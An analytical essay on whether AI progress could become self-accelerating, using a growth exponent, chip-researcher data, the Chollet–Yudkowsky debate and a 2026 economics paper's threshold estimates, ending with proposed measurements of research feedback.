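*A* is capability, *dA*/*dt* is how quickly it rises, and *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *φ* (phi) describes how strongly existing capability helps or hinders further improvement when people, money and other outside resources stay constant. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *φ*) times as long as the last, so if the first takes ten years, the next two take:

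| *φ* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 10 years | 7 years | 5 years |

"Speeding up its own growth" can therefore mean two things. If *φ* is above 0, capability rises by a larger amount each year. If *φ* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as well. When *φ* is 0.5, better tools help people make better tools, but each doubling of capability takes 41% longer than the last. An explosion requires *φ* above 1, but people who point to a feedback loop have usually shown only that it is above 0.

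In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz thought that if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to existing knowledge, science would take off quickly without any AI. In that case, where *φ* equals 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, like savings at a fixed interest rate. Those intervals may be short or long, depending on the growth rate.

When *φ* is 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 34 years. No real system can do that, so *φ* would have to fall at some point. Its value also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Squaring the scale changes *φ* but keeps it on the same side of 1, while taking a logarithm can turn steady exponential growth into linear growth.

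### Eighteen times as many researchers

In practice, people and money rarely stay constant, which makes *φ* hard to observe. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, it finds that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. In its best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

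These figures give a rough estimate of *φ*. If we take the period to be 42 years and each doubling to take two, chip density doubled 21 times. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. So the number of researchers had to double about 0.2 times for each doubling in density to keep growth steady, and *φ* is 1 minus that, or about 0.8. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, the next doubling would take about 36 years instead of two.

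This estimate assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If researchers duplicate each other's work, crowding causes part of the fall in productivity, and *φ* is closer to 1.

The same pattern appears in the US economy as a whole. *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) summarises evidence that the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has fluctuated only slightly. For illustration, if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and productivity by a steady 1%, *φ* is −2. This is much lower than the figure for chips, partly because productivity and chip density are measured in such different units, but both are below 1.

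Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues explain exponential growth as the result of large increases in research effort that offset this decline. If the extra effort comes from outside, through population growth or government budgets, progress will slow when those sources run out. But if greater capability itself supplies more research effort, there is a second feedback loop that *φ* doesn't include.

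If research effort had risen in proportion to chip density, the total exponent would have been 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and growth would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. But density rose by a factor of about two million while the number of researchers rose by a factor of about eighteen, so better chips brought in very little additional human effort. Explosive growth is therefore possible despite falling research productivity, but only if each gain in capability brings in enough new research effort to make up for the fall.

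### Intel's chips help design Intel's chips

Ramez Naam called Intel an existing superintelligence in a 2010 essay that Vinding quotes at length. He described a direct loop in which Intel's faster chips go into its engineers' computers, which can then run more sophisticated simulations and do more of the design work, helping the engineers produce even faster chips. Naam argued that this loop had changed people's lives enormously without leading to runaway growth.

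The loop might be weaker than it sounds because faster computers shorten only part of the work of designing a chip. In a hypothetical 36-month project, engineers spend 12 months waiting for simulations. Computers that are twice as fast cut the wait to six months, and doubling the speed again cuts it to three. The project then takes 30 months, then 27, but it can never take less than the 24 months needed for the other work.

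Even these savings assume that Intel keeps designing the same chip. A new chip with twice as many gates needs at least twice as much simulation to test it equally thoroughly, so computers that are twice as fast may only keep the wait at 12 months. The engineers need the faster computers, but mostly to keep the next design from taking longer. This fits the estimate for *φ*, which already includes whatever help the designers got from their machines.

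Naam's own evidence was that Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers had slowed over time, as had growth at Intel and most other large technology companies. This is rather weak evidence about capability, because a company can run out of new customers while its products improve as fast as ever. The number of researchers per doubling is much better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

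Vinding adds that even the largest companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about a team that creates 1% of the technology it uses, but the two disagree about AI. Vinding thinks that a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would again have to improve the whole economy. He accepts that the world economy's growth rate has jumped in the past, but thinks recent trends are a reason to doubt that it will jump again.

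Results may also improve more slowly than hardware. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an argument against an intelligence explosion cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential improvements in hardware led to only linear gains.

### Does civilisation improve in a straight line?

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A gifted person 10,000 years ago might have known only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and never learned to write, and so could do little with the gift. Chollet concluded that civilisation, not any individual, would eventually create superhuman AI. He thought civilisation had long been improving itself, and that better artificial brains would join this process without changing its character, because other parts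 of the system would limit their effect.

Chollet also thought the process was roughly linear. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he pointed out that the number of researchers and the amount of computing power in science had grown exponentially, yet we didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940. If he is right, *φ* for science is well below 0, since even a value of 0 would have given faster progress with so many more resources.

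Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. He thought world GDP growth was enough to refute the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. It does refute the claim in that general form. But GDP growth has come partly from more people, more capital and more research, so it is compatible with a *φ* far below 1 and gives little support to an intelligence explosion.

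Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), another response to Chollet, takes the middle position that science has been accelerating because people use its results to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. None of the three has a unit for scientific understanding, so they can't settle whether progress has been linear or accelerating.

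Yudkowsky's better reply is that civilisation may be a poor guide to what a system built differently could do. In the game Kasparov against the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because they can communicate only through slow speech and writing. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed human knowledge of the game.

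Go is an unusually favourable example, since the rules never change and the program can play millions of games against itself. Medicine is much less favourable because, as a participant in Grace's reading group pointed out, even a superintelligent drug developer would at first have to wait years to see what happened to the patients.

Yudkowsky himself expected some bottlenecks. He guessed that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, and that computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. If a thousandfold increase in the researchers' speed gives a fiftyfold gain, each doubling raises the rate of progress by about 48%, an exponent of 0.57. If that speed rose in proportion to capability, growth would accelerate for any *φ* above 0.43. The chip estimate of 0.8 is above this threshold and the illustrative −2 for the whole economy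 is far below it, so two sides that agreed about the bottlenecks could still disagree about whether an explosion would follow.

### Why should AI differ from an organisation?

Katja Grace noticed that people usually argue for an intelligence explosion without mentioning software. An organisation can also improve its members, its procedures and its ways of sharing information, then use its greater intelligence to find further improvements. She argued that anyone who expects an explosion from AI but not from organisations needs "a story" about why the argument applies to one and not the other. She didn't think such stories were hard to find, but she thought they were worth considering.

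One participant suggested that an organisation would need a large first-mover advantage. For example, it might discover a drug that greatly improved its members' thinking but that rivals refused to adopt because of a taboo. Grace replied that whether an organisation could rapidly become much more intelligent is a separate question from whether others would keep up. She mostly wanted to know about the first, and a first-mover advantage mainly affects the second.

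A reader of Hanson's blog offered a different account in 2008. Building better computers takes existing computers, but also factories, money and many thousands of hours of skilled work. A computer mouse can't write Windows XP by itself overnight. The reader argued that a self-improving AI, however, would supply everything needed for its next version. Someone replied by asking why such an AI would be so much more autonomous than a team with self-improving tools. That seems the right question, because the reader assumed the AI's independence without explaining it, and AI still depends on chip factories and power stations.

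Copying better explains how AI capability could speed up its own growth. Bostrom listed several advantages of digital minds, including that people could easily edit and duplicate them, and that the copies could share memories and goals. Yudkowsky drew the same contrast with people, who each have to start learning from scratch. Intel couldn't copy its best engineer, so it had to hire and train others. If an AI can do an engineer's work, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow and apply an improvement in one to all of them. Greater capability would then add research effort directly, which better chips mostly didn't do.

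However, copies of an AI remove the need for people only if they can do all the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a mixture of people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure, and needn't involve one AI rewriting itself. In that case, the system improving itself is an AI company, which is a composite system like Intel, and the two differ in how strongly their improvements speed up further improvement. The paper also warns that AI's help with research doesn't prove that a sustained process of recursive improvement exists.

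### Fifteen per cent per point

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the strength of that loop. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside resources such as staff and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from the full automation of research. If ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short, a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

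Their model has two loops. In one, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, which is the role of *φ*. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

*φ* + (response of discoveries to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

where each response is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the other.

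Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has required a doubling of research effort. (When algorithmic efficiency triples, training an AI of the same capability takes a third of the computing power.) For the process to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency would have to make AI useful enough to researchers to double research effort again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by the equivalent of about 4.5 points, so each point has to add roughly 15% to research effort.

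Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic introduced its coding agent. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and a fourfold benefit at the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

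The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. The paper cites another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Applying the same method to these figures gives two of the rows below.

| | Gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|
| Needed, if efficiency triples each year | 15% |
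| Needed, if efficiency grows tenfold each year | 7% |
| Estimated from a fourfold productivity gain | 9% |
| Estimated from a twofold productivity gain | 4% |

If we assume faster algorithmic progress and the fourfold gain, AI would already have passed the threshold. I doubt that it has, because people overestimate their own gains and staff time is only one input to research. The fourfold figure also came from users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points came from a different model. But the table shows that we can conclude little from the difference between 9% and 15%.

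The gain per point could also have risen recently without showing in the average. If AI made researchers 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points and 3.1 times as productive over the next eight, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the recent gain would be close to 15% per point. For the Anthropic staff who rated themselves 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, the gain per point would be near the threshold if that model were 16 points above the starting point, and below it if the model were much further ahead.

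Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI makes one of them need almost no computing power, overall efficiency can only double. Cunningham and colleagues call short accelerations like this growth spurts. Research may also need more computing power for experiments, and some better algorithms may work well only in larger training runs.

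Better AI also earns revenue that can pay for more chips and data, which creates another feedback loop. Counting this loop makes acceleration easier to achieve, but an AI company could then speed up for years by spending more, even while the loop through algorithms remained weak.

### What would show a change

Faster AI progress alone wouldn't show that the process had become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold. If progress speeds up because these inputs are growing faster, the speedup may simply come from companies spending more.

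Those companies hold most of the data needed to tell the difference. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the agents have become much more valuable, but it also means the company is putting more effort into research. Outsiders can't tell how much more without knowing the starting share.

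The most useful missing measurement is how much research effort one more point of capability adds. Companies could estimate it in a randomised trial by giving some research teams a new model and others its predecessor, while keeping staff and computing budgets equal. The trial would have to measure research progress rather than lines of code. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

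Researchers would also need to measure capability outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow skills that a computer can check, such as optimising code, than in broad ones. AI could then quickly get better at improving AI while an architect's meetings with clients and builders took as long as before.

Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was rising. A more direct test would be to follow a team that kept the same people and computing budget for several years and changed only its AI. If each doubling of its algorithms' efficiency took less time than the last, the loop would be sustaining itself, at least for that team and while the pattern lasted.
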